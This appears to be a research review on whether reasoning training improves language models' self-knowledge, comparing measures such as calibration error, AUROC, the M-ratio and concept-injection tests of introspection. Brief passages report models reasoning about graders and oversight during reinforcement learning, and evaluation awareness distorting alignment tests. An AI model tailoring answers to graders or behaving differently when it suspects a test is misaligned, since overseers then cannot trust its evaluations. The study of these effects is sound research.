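# Telling general capability gains apart from targeted self-modeling in trained language models

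## Two explanations for better self-knowledge after reasoning training

A language model has self-knowledge to the extent that it can accurately answer questions about itself, including its identity, abilities, likely behavior, internal states and current situation. Researchers test this by comparing the model's answers with facts about it that they can check. Scores often rise after reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers, mostly on exercises in mathematics, code and logic. One explanation is that the training makes the model more capable in general, which raises its scores on most tests, including those of self-knowledge. The other is that something in the training rewards the model for representing itself.

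Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, measured one such rise by comparing chat models with reasoning models built on the same base. One pair was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained on mathematics, code and logic problems. Both answered 1,000 trivia questions and rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Their accuracy was nearly the same, 71.8% for the chat model and 72.7% for the reasoning model, but the reasoning model's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat model. Across six reasoning models and six datasets, the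 reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that better task performance cannot account for the gain in calibration. But equal accuracy on trivia does not rule out general capability as the cause, because trivia accuracy is a narrow measure of capability. The reasoning model had also acquired a general habit of trying alternatives and backtracking, and its calibration dropped significantly when the researchers removed that habit from the chain of thought. Chat models became better calibrated, without retraining, when their prompts included worked examples of this habit. Prompting a model to reason explicitly about its own confidence helped only a little. These results suggest that the gain comes from a general skill the model uses while answering.

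Part of the gain may come from the model sounding less sure, rather than from better self-knowledge. The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% and 95% confidence bins but got only about 72% right, so any training that lowered its stated confidence somewhat would have reduced its calibration error. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. In this pair it rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. In a pair of GLM models it rose from 0.675 to 0.777 while accuracy again barely changed, so a less confident tone cannot explain all of the improvement. The before-and-after comparison is compatible with several causes, and which of them are plausible depends partly on what the training contained.

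### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. That corpus includes a good deal of writing about AI assistants, which the model can later use to describe itself.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example responses. Developers collect prompts x with responses y and adjust the model π to maximize the sum of log π(y | x), which makes those responses more probable (notation from *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). The model learns to reproduce whatever the responses contain, including remarks about the speaker.

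Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. It can shift how the model talks about itself if the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in how they describe the model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an automatic check grades them. The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training maximizes the expected value of R over the model's attempts. The model is not given an example answer to copy, so any statement it makes about itself on the way to a correct answer can become more frequent.

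Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually through supervised fine-tuning. The student can pick up behaviors that the teacher developed during reinforcement learning, even if the student itself is not trained with reinforcement learning.

Real training recipes mix imitation, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 first used SFT on chains of thought, then reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 others. They then returned to the base model, trained it on that set with SFT, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Much of the data for the second SFT stage came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing checkpoints (saved copies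 of the model) from before and after that stage does not isolate the effect of imitation.

### Kinds of self-knowledge

The simplest kind of self-knowledge is facts about identity, such as the model's name, its developer, and the date its training data ends. A single sentence in the training data or the prompt can supply them.

Knowing which questions one can answer is different, because it requires a separate judgment for each question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail at better than chance, but this ability improved with general capability only in the Claude family, not in the Llama or GPT families. If general capability alone drove this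 kind of self-knowledge, one would expect the trend in all three.

In self-prediction, a model predicts some property of its own response to a prompt without first producing the response. The prediction can be about a single answer or a tendency, such as how often the model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes reports on internal states from self-prediction. In Lindsey's view, a model may predict itself better than others can because it has access to its own learned abstractions, which does not show that it monitors its own processing. To test for such monitoring, Lindsey uses concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to the network, and checks whether the model notices. Models do so at least sometimes, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether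 AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets two conditions for introspection: privileged access, meaning information that an equally well-informed outsider lacks, and a computation about the model's own processing. An accurate report can fail the second condition if the model merely retrieves a true description of itself stored during fine-tuning.

The last kind of self-knowledge is situational awareness, which means knowing whether the current prompt is part of a test, training or ordinary use. Most of the evidence is in the prompt itself, so skill at reading texts should help a lot.

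Nothing guarantees that these kinds rise together. A study that finds better calibration has not found better introspection.

### Paths from training to a higher score

The two main explanations correspond to two paths in a causal diagram:

training → general capability → self-knowledge

training → self-knowledge

Suppose for simplicity that the effects add up. Training raises capability by an amount g, each unit of capability raises self-knowledge by b, and training also changes self-knowledge by an amount d that does not pass through capability. The total change in self-knowledge is then g·b + d, and a before-and-after comparison measures only this sum. A gain of 10 points could be 10 + 0, 2 + 8, or 14 − 4. In the last case, the direct effect of training harms self-knowledge, but the capability gain hides the harm. The obvious next step is to adjust for capability statistically, though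 the adjustment can introduce its own bias.

Self-modeling pressure is a feature of training that rewards a model for representing itself, not only for being more competent. Such pressure would make d positive, but a positive d does not establish it, because two other factors can also raise scores at constant capability.

One rival explanation is imitation, in which the model learns to repeat self-descriptions from its training data. These can come from distillation. The LessWrong post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that 21% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses in one SFT dataset, on a shared set of safety prompts, already voiced a suspicion of being in a test. They can also come from text about AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations and scored each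 prediction by its correlation with measured behavior. When models saw the exact test items, the correlation was +0.24 for questions about themselves and +0.28 for questions about "capable AI agents in general". The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behavior, at +0.35. Blandfort and Pawar infer that the models share a picture of how assistants behave, learned from text. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families do, even when the other models are stronger. This advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, so some self-specific information seems to exist without reasoning training.

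The other rival explanation is that training makes a model more willing or able to report something its activations already represented. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations from before the model starts its answer encode how hard the problem is for that particular model, and that this predicts the model's success better than how hard the problem is for humans. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Vogel in which models may suppress an introspective signal that can still be recovered from their logits, the raw scores for each possible next word.

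A model's output and internal representations can also change separately during reinforcement learning. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. Its first-try accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected planted reasoning errors about equally well at every checkpoint, with AUROC between 0.798 and 0.840. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), an OLMo 3 model was trained for 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Its recall of information in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe for the same information showed no trend. Neither experiment concerns self-knowledge, and stable probe performance is weak evidence that nothing inside changed, but the results make the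 reporting explanation a serious candidate.

The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Where the gain should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | On self-knowledge tests and unrelated tests together, and in predicting other models as much as oneself | A gain between two models of equal general capability |
| Self-modeling pressure | More in predicting oneself than in predicting comparable models, and only after training that contains the rewarding feature | The same gain after developers take that feature out |
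| Imitation | On topics that the training text covers, including claims that are true of the text's source and false of the model | Accurate answers about facts that no training text contains |
| Reporting | In the model's answers, with no matching change in what probes can read from its activations | Probe accuracy that rises in step with the answers |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. A single SFT stage might improve its general reasoning, train it to copy a teacher's remarks about tests, and make it more likely to express doubt.

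### "The Reasoning Trap"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Position: The Reasoning Trap*, argue that better general reasoning unavoidably improves situational awareness, which they define broadly to include abilities from recognizing oneself as an AI to predicting one's own behavior. A valid rule of inference holds for any subject, so one may conclude Q from "P" and "if P then Q" whether P is about the weather or the reasoner. They conclude that any improvement in reasoning about arbitrary subjects is also an improvement in reasoning about oneself, which they call the Inward Turn Principle.

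The formal version writes ΔR(ext) for the improvement in a system's reasoning about the outside world and ΔR(self) for the improvement in its reasoning about itself. For any general-purpose improvement,

ΔR(ext) > 0 implies ΔR(self) ≥ 0,

and the inequality is strict when the improvement lies in general inference and not in memorized facts. The reason they give is that the same network weights process sentences about metals and sentences about language models. A theorem then adds premises. Current models already hold some true beliefs about themselves, such as that they are AI systems with a training cutoff. Better reasoning draws more conclusions from those beliefs, so situational awareness cannot fall and, for a large enough improvement in reasoning, must rise.

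The argument is weakest where it moves from logic to training. A rule can be valid everywhere without a network applying it equally well everywhere. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for example, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the starting value, then ran reinforcement learning on harder puzzles of two types. The model improved on the type that suits forward working but made essentially no progress on the other, although the reward covered both, and its overall accuracy stalled near 60%. A model whose supervised fine-tuning data had shown both forward and backward working passed 95%. If a skill can fail to transfer between two related types of puzzle, shared weights alone do not ensure that it transfers from algebra to self-description, and the "≥" in the proposition allows for zero transfer.

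A second problem is accuracy. The theorem is about the number of conclusions a model reaches, and a better reasoner with false premises about itself will reach more false ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model reasons that systems trained on human feedback produce preference-aligned outputs, that it produces such outputs, and that it was therefore probably trained on human feedback. Sahoo and colleagues label this modus ponens, but it affirms the consequent. A model that had merely imitated such a system would produce the same kind of outputs. Whether the conclusion is right depends on facts about how developers train models, which better logic does not provide.

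The paper reports no experiments, so it also doesn't measure how large the effect is. It calculates that a balanced improvement yields 33% more situational awareness than a concentrated one, using a formula that multiplies gains in deduction, induction and abduction. But the formula is an assumption, and the inputs are invented for illustration.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training improves self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, switching on reasoning improved item-informed self-prediction for two of three frontier models, and predictions about AI agents in general improved alongside it. That fits the Inward Turn Principle well, though what improved was a theory of assistants. These experiments varied reasoning at the time of answering, not reasoning training. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared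 a model before and after training. SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 46.6 to 67.2. The paper also measured how well the model declined unanswerable questions, using F1, which combines precision (the share of its refusals that were right) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined). F1 rose from 54.2 to 60.8 with no instruction about abstaining, but fell from 70.2 to 64.7 when the model was explicitly told to abstain where appropriate.

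The fall came entirely from recall, which dropped from 59.5 to 49.9 while precision rose from 85.6 to 92.3. The trained model declined less often and was more often right when it did. That looks like a higher threshold for declining, which the reporting explanation accounts for at least as well as a loss of self-knowledge does. Expressions of uncertainty can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models correct themselves and express doubt more than other models do, but these are not the behaviors most associated with correct answers.

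Even if every step of the Inward Turn argument held, it would show only that g·b is not negative. It would not constrain d, so the direct path would remain possible.

### The case for self-modeling pressure

During RLVR a model learns from its own attempts, and information about itself could help it earn reward. A model that can tell which of its steps are unreliable can check only those. A model that can work out how its answer will be graded can tailor the answer to the grader, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Developers can also reward self-knowledge directly, as *KnowRL* (2025) does for accurate and consistent estimates of what the model knows. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar note that nothing in pretraining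 or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, which leaves RLVR as the most likely source of self-modeling among the usual training stages. However, rewarding correct answers encourages self-modeling only where it helps the model get answers right.

### What depends on the answer

If reasoning training improves self-knowledge mainly by raising general capability, developers can forecast a future model's self-knowledge from its expected scores on general benchmarks. They could also do little to change it, since Sahoo and colleagues would be right that no general method improves reasoning about the world while provably leaving reasoning about oneself unchanged. If training directly causes much of the improvement, two models with the same general scores can differ widely in what they know about themselves, and developers won't be able to predict the difference from benchmarks.

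If reasoning training improves self-knowledge directly, developers could also adjust self-knowledge by changing the training. Li and colleagues added a stage before the usual mathematics training in which the model compared pairs of written solutions and judged which was more trustworthy. At 14 billion parameters, this raised abstention F1 by 5.6 points and the mathematics average by 2.2 points over the standard recipe. The added stage rewarded the model for judging solutions it was shown and included no questions about the model itself, so a change in training can affect scores of this kind without any pressure toward self-modeling. The small rise in mathematics suggests that general capability may also explain part of the gain. Developers would not want to push every kind of self-knowledge in the same direction, because better calibrated confidence makes a model more useful, whereas awareness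 of being tested has already distorted the results of alignment evaluations.

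## Choosing a measure that general skill alone cannot improve

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer it gives. Before reasoning training, it gets 60% of its answers right, so its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. After training, it gets 88% right, and the error shrinks to 2 points. The error shrinks only because the model gets more answers right. It still states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so its confidence doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A researcher who looked only at the error would wrongly report a large gain in self-knowledge.

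The error in this example is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by stated confidence and weight the gap in each bin by the number of answers n that it holds:

calibration error = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones and counts ties as half. A model that always reports 90% confidence produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 before and after training, the same as for random confidence ratings.

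Calibration error and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 16 points, mostly from the wrong answers. But its AUROC is 1, the maximum, and a user who discarded every answer below 95% confidence would keep only correct ones.

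### Separating task skill from confidence

AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence, but it still rises with skill at the task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain why using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of internal evidence, a single number x. Positive sentences produce values of x that follow one bell curve and negative sentences produce values that follow another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" whenever x exceeds a threshold. Task skill, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves:

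d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Confidence is based on the same evidence as the answer. The answer is probably right when x is far from the threshold, and x falls far from the threshold more often when the curves are far apart. An ideal observer uses all of its evidence when it rates its confidence. With a threshold midway between the curves, a d′ of 1 gives it 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66, while a d′ of 2 gives it 84% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80. The observer uses its evidence perfectly in both cases, so the entire rise in AUROC comes from task skill.

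Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. Dividing by the model's real task skill gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 but its ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers.

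Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models had to judge a sentence's tone, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90. AUROC followed task skill closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek on the tone task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio. When different models did the same task, their skill was usually similar and the two measures mostly agreed. But reasoning training is meant to change skill, so AUROC can mislead in a study that compares a model before and after training.

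The M-ratio has faults too. Recent work in psychology has challenged the long-held view that it is independent of task skill and of a general tendency to be confident. But Servajean and Servajean cite a comparison of several measures that recommends it as a default. The M-ratio is also designed for tasks with two possible answers, and most tests of language models don't have that format.

### The M-ratio on open-ended questions

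In an earlier version of the paper, Cacioli used the M-ratio on trivia questions with free-form answers, then withdrew the results. A free-form question has no pair of stimuli to tell apart, so computing the ratio requires treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and the confidence bins as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is near 1 however good or bad the model's confidence is. The small remaining differences between models reflected whether confidence varied more among their right answers or their wrong ones.

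The replacement comes from information theory:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, which is 0.97 bits at 60% accuracy and 0.53 bits at 88%. I is the number of bits by which knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. A model that always reports 90% confidence scores 0 at either accuracy, and Cacioli's hypothetical Model B scores 1. The measure doesn't require normal distributions and works with any number of possible answers.

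Cacioli applied it to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 questions, taking confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers rather than from their stated confidence. The second version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking on both measures, with more accurate models having less informative confidence. This ranking did not hold after a check of the grading, though it would have been striking evidence that self-knowledge does not simply follow general skill. The automatic grader often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of the answers that human graders had accepted from one model and 26% of those from another.

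With a better grader, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its normalized information fell from 0.328 to 0.206, moving it from first to third among the four models on that measure. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one question set and was zero on the other. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship, because random orderings produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

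Other findings held up. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered accuracy but left the informativeness of confidence nearly unchanged in three of the four. Models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy when the least confident half of their answers was discarded. Llama-3-Base went from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma-2, whose confidence was the least informative, went from 62.7% to 80.1%.

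This grading error matters when comparing a model before and after reasoning training, because the training can change how long the answers are. If the grader mishandles long answers, the scores would then show a change in self-knowledge even if there was none. Checking a sample of grades by hand at every checkpoint is tedious, but it would have caught the problem here.

Normalized information also still depends on task skill. For the ideal observer described above, it roughly triples, from about 0.06 to about 0.19, as d′ goes from 1 to 2. Dividing by H adjusts for how often the model is right, but not for how much evidence it has about each answer. In Cacioli's data, the measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. A study that needs to correct for skill can therefore use two-choice tasks and the M-ratio, or compare models on open-ended questions where their accuracy is the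 same, though this introduces selection problems.

### Predicting success across model generations

In the coding study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, AUROC measures how well a model tells feasible tasks from infeasible ones. It rose with general capability only in the Claude family. The Claude models' overconfidence also fell steadily, while that of the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

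The researchers set the reasoning budget of reasoning models to zero for these forecasts. Otherwise, a model could solve the task in its chain of thought and then report how that went, so its forecast would reflect skill at the task rather than knowledge of its own abilities.

Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues separates caution from discrimination. Models were offered nine coding contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfill about half. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and earned more, but its AUROC did not improve. It had learned to decline more often but had learned much less about which contracts to decline. On long software tasks, where models could reason and updated their forecasts after every step, the reasoning models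 did no better than the others. This result counts against a large general benefit from reasoning training, though the researchers tested only two reasoning models from each of two developers, and those models differed from the rest in many other ways.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment from December 2026 in which recent models underestimated rather than overestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a summary of general capability. Variengien suspects that such estimates come more from text about earlier models than from anything a model has learned from its own performance. If so, the estimates stay roughly the same as ability grows, and overconfidence gradually turns into underconfidence. A model tested near the point of change would look almost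 perfectly calibrated.

Even a real rise in AUROC can come from a fairly shallow cue. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer a factual multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other domains, they tracked consistency, or how strongly the model favored one option over the rest. Consistent answers are often right, so this cue can raise AUROC on many tests, but it cannot identify errors that a model makes every time. Tracking consistency is still a limited kind of self-knowledge, because consistency is a fact about the model. To test for self-knowledge beyond this, researchers can compute AUROC using only questions that the model answers the same way in repeated attempts.

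### Claims to know and actual knowledge

A simpler measure is to ask a model whether it knows something and then check. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did this with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in a given month or a company's share price at the end of the month. They were interested because testing a model's forecasts on past events is pointless if the model already knows the outcomes. In one prompt, the model has to pick the right value from a short list. In another, each value is listed twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess after an admission of not knowing.

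To avoid giving credit for general skill, the researchers excluded any figure that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value from the accuracy score. For Federal Reserve decisions, where "unchanged" is right in 78% of months, they gave rises, cuts and holds equal weight. Chance accuracy after these steps is about 27%.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. The accuracy figure covers the 1,340 facts that remained after the controls, while the claims cover all 2,226. Lucky guesses also inflate the accuracy. If GPT-5 either knew a value or guessed at random, it would need to know about 67% of the facts to score 76%, which is still far above 38%. It correctly answered 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know.

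Part of that 34-point difference comes from the dates of the events. Claims and accuracy both drop for events near or after the end of the training data, so a model could do fairly well by using the date in the question. Within the same period, the difference for GPT-5 shrinks to 18 points. For GPT-4o it was 39 points, although GPT-4o was much less accurate, with 50% of answers right. In this comparison, the more accurate model's claims were less informative.

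Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed knowledge for dates up to early 2023, closer to its official cutoff of December 2023. These date-based claims seem to follow what the model has learned about its training period more than what it can recall.

A model's willingness to make a claim can also change while its knowledge stays the same. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were before the event, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. If a change to the prompt can do this, so can training, and a researcher who counted claims would mistake the drop for a loss of self-knowledge.

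Measuring what a model does instead of what it says doesn't fully avoid the problem. A model that knows its limits should ask for help on problems it can't solve, so its tool use could serve as a measure. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted a sentence of either confidence or doubt near the end of a reasoning model's chain of thought, then let it choose between answering and calling a tool. Across nine open-weight models, doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. But only 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do unaided, 2 points better than random selection. Training that only makes a model express doubt more often could therefore increase its requests for help without directing them to the problems it can't solve.

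### Concept injection

For reports on internal states, there is normally no answer key. Concept injection creates one by putting a known state into the network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, describe a typical procedure. The researcher runs the model on the phrase "Here is a word:" followed by the concept, and averages the activations at the concept word. Subtracting the average for 99 other words leaves a direction v that is specific to the concept, which the researcher scales to length 1. During the test, the researcher adds it to the model's activations h at a chosen layer:

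h → h + α · r · v

The constant r is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength, so α = 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation.

In the original experiments, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked what it detected. Trials without an injection show how often the model raises a false alarm. The method's main advantage is that the text is identical on both kinds of trial, so the model cannot tell them apart by reading well. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable" and reports that the trends across models were complex and depended on post-training.

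Later work showed that a model can pass a yes-or-no version of the test without noticing the injection as such. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that the injection made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to say "yes" in general, which explained all of its apparent success. The post *Introspection or entropy?* describes how to check for this directly by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection and seeing whether "yes" becomes more likely there too. The post concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

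Asking where the injection happened avoids the bias toward "yes". Rubin and colleagues gave models nine numbered sentences, perturbed the activations on one of them, and asked which it was. With injections of strength 4 at the lowest layer, the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has had no post-training, chose correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11% by chance. At layer 6 and the same strength, its accuracy was 37.7%. Two checkpoints can therefore score differently because the same injection disturbs them differently, so a fair comparison needs a range of layers and strengths for each checkpoint.

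They also trained a probe to find the perturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance, so the injection was easy to detect in the activations long before the model could report it. Even in a network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%. Some of the later improvement in the model's answers may come from following the question better, since a checkpoint that can't answer questions about numbered sentences will fail even if it detects the perturbation. A control question in the same format, with an answer visible in the text, would measure that skill separately.

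### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, sets two conditions for introspection and uses them to decide what a test must show. The first is privileged access, which a test fails to show if anyone could recover the right answer from the input alone. The second, which the paper calls second-order computation, requires a representation about another representation, such as one that amounts to "my answer was a guess". The paper's example of access without second-order computation is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate and would have a direct causal link to the internal state, but it would not monitor anything.

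Singh and colleagues first re-tested experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who computed a label for each sentence from the model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Success was supposed to show that the model could inspect its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings alone, before the network had processed them, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They found the same for a later study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. For one of that study's labels, a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names got 57% right, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

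They also derived labels from a direction in the activations fitted to randomly shuffled data, so the labels no longer matched any meaning in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. This result is weaker evidence than the classifier results, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

The other re-test concerned concept injection. An injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model could pass the test by reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also labeled many gaslight trials as injections. When the models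 could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on who the outsider is and what they can do. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They re-examined a claim that a model can work out its own sampling temperature. GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered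 "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence and prompt. Researchers also use this comparison for predictions of behavior.

That clearly shows how knowledge of texts can pass for self-knowledge, but temperature is an unfavorable test case. It acts on the output probabilities after the network has computed them, so the activations that produce a word do not reflect the temperature used to select it. A model that fails this test could still have access to states that exist inside the network.

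A study of reasoning training needs to show privileged access if it claims that a model has learned something about itself that general skill would not supply. It also needs to show second-order computation only if it claims that the model monitors its own processing. Stable answers don't establish either condition. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves were highly repeatable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but described other models about as well as the models that gave them.

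### The case that some models introspect

The critics worked mainly with open-weight models, and Singh and colleagues could not run their gaslight condition on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also concede that a model might monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. In that case, confusing a prompt with an injection would not show that the model lacks introspection. In Lindsey's experiments, models sometimes named the injected concept correctly, which a general push toward "yes" does not explain. Some could also use their recall of earlier intentions to distinguish text they had written from text the experimenter had inserted into their responses.

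Perhaps the most useful positive evidence for designing a study comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option, and the models then reported those weights accurately. General knowledge about AI models could not have supplied random weights, and the experiment had strong controls against inferring them from the input. The models may have stored a description of themselves without monitoring anything as they chose, but that would still count as self-knowledge in the broad sense.

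In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on concept injection and re-ran existing experiments on a wide range of models. The review also considers models that deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves, which could hide an ability they have. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders cannot examine. Shiller thinks researchers with access to those models must now show that they are different. That seems fair, and it makes yes-or-no injection detection a poor main outcome for a study on open models.

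### Controls for each measure

| Measure | What can raise the score without better self-knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | More right answers at the same stated confidence | Report AUROC as well, on questions where accuracy is equal |
| AUROC | Greater task skill, which leaves more evidence for confidence to draw on | M-ratio on two-choice tasks; equal accuracy on other tasks |
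| M-ratio | On open-ended questions it is near 1 for any model and measures nothing useful | Use it only on two-choice tasks |
| Normalized information | Greater task skill, or answers in a form that suits the grader | Equal accuracy, and a check of grades by hand at each checkpoint |
| Forecasts of success | Solving the task before making the forecast | No reasoning before the forecast |
| Claims to know a fact | Guessing from the date in the question | Compare facts from the same period, and vary the wording |
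| Yes-or-no injection detection | A general push toward "yes", or a reaction to anything unusual | Unrelated yes-or-no questions, and trials that manipulate only the prompt |
| Locating an injection | Better understanding of the question | The same question about a difference visible in the text |
| Predicting labels made from activations | Reading the input | A classifier that sees only the input embeddings |
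| Reporting sampling temperature | Judging the style of the text | Another model's judgment of the same text |

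## Comparing models of equal capability

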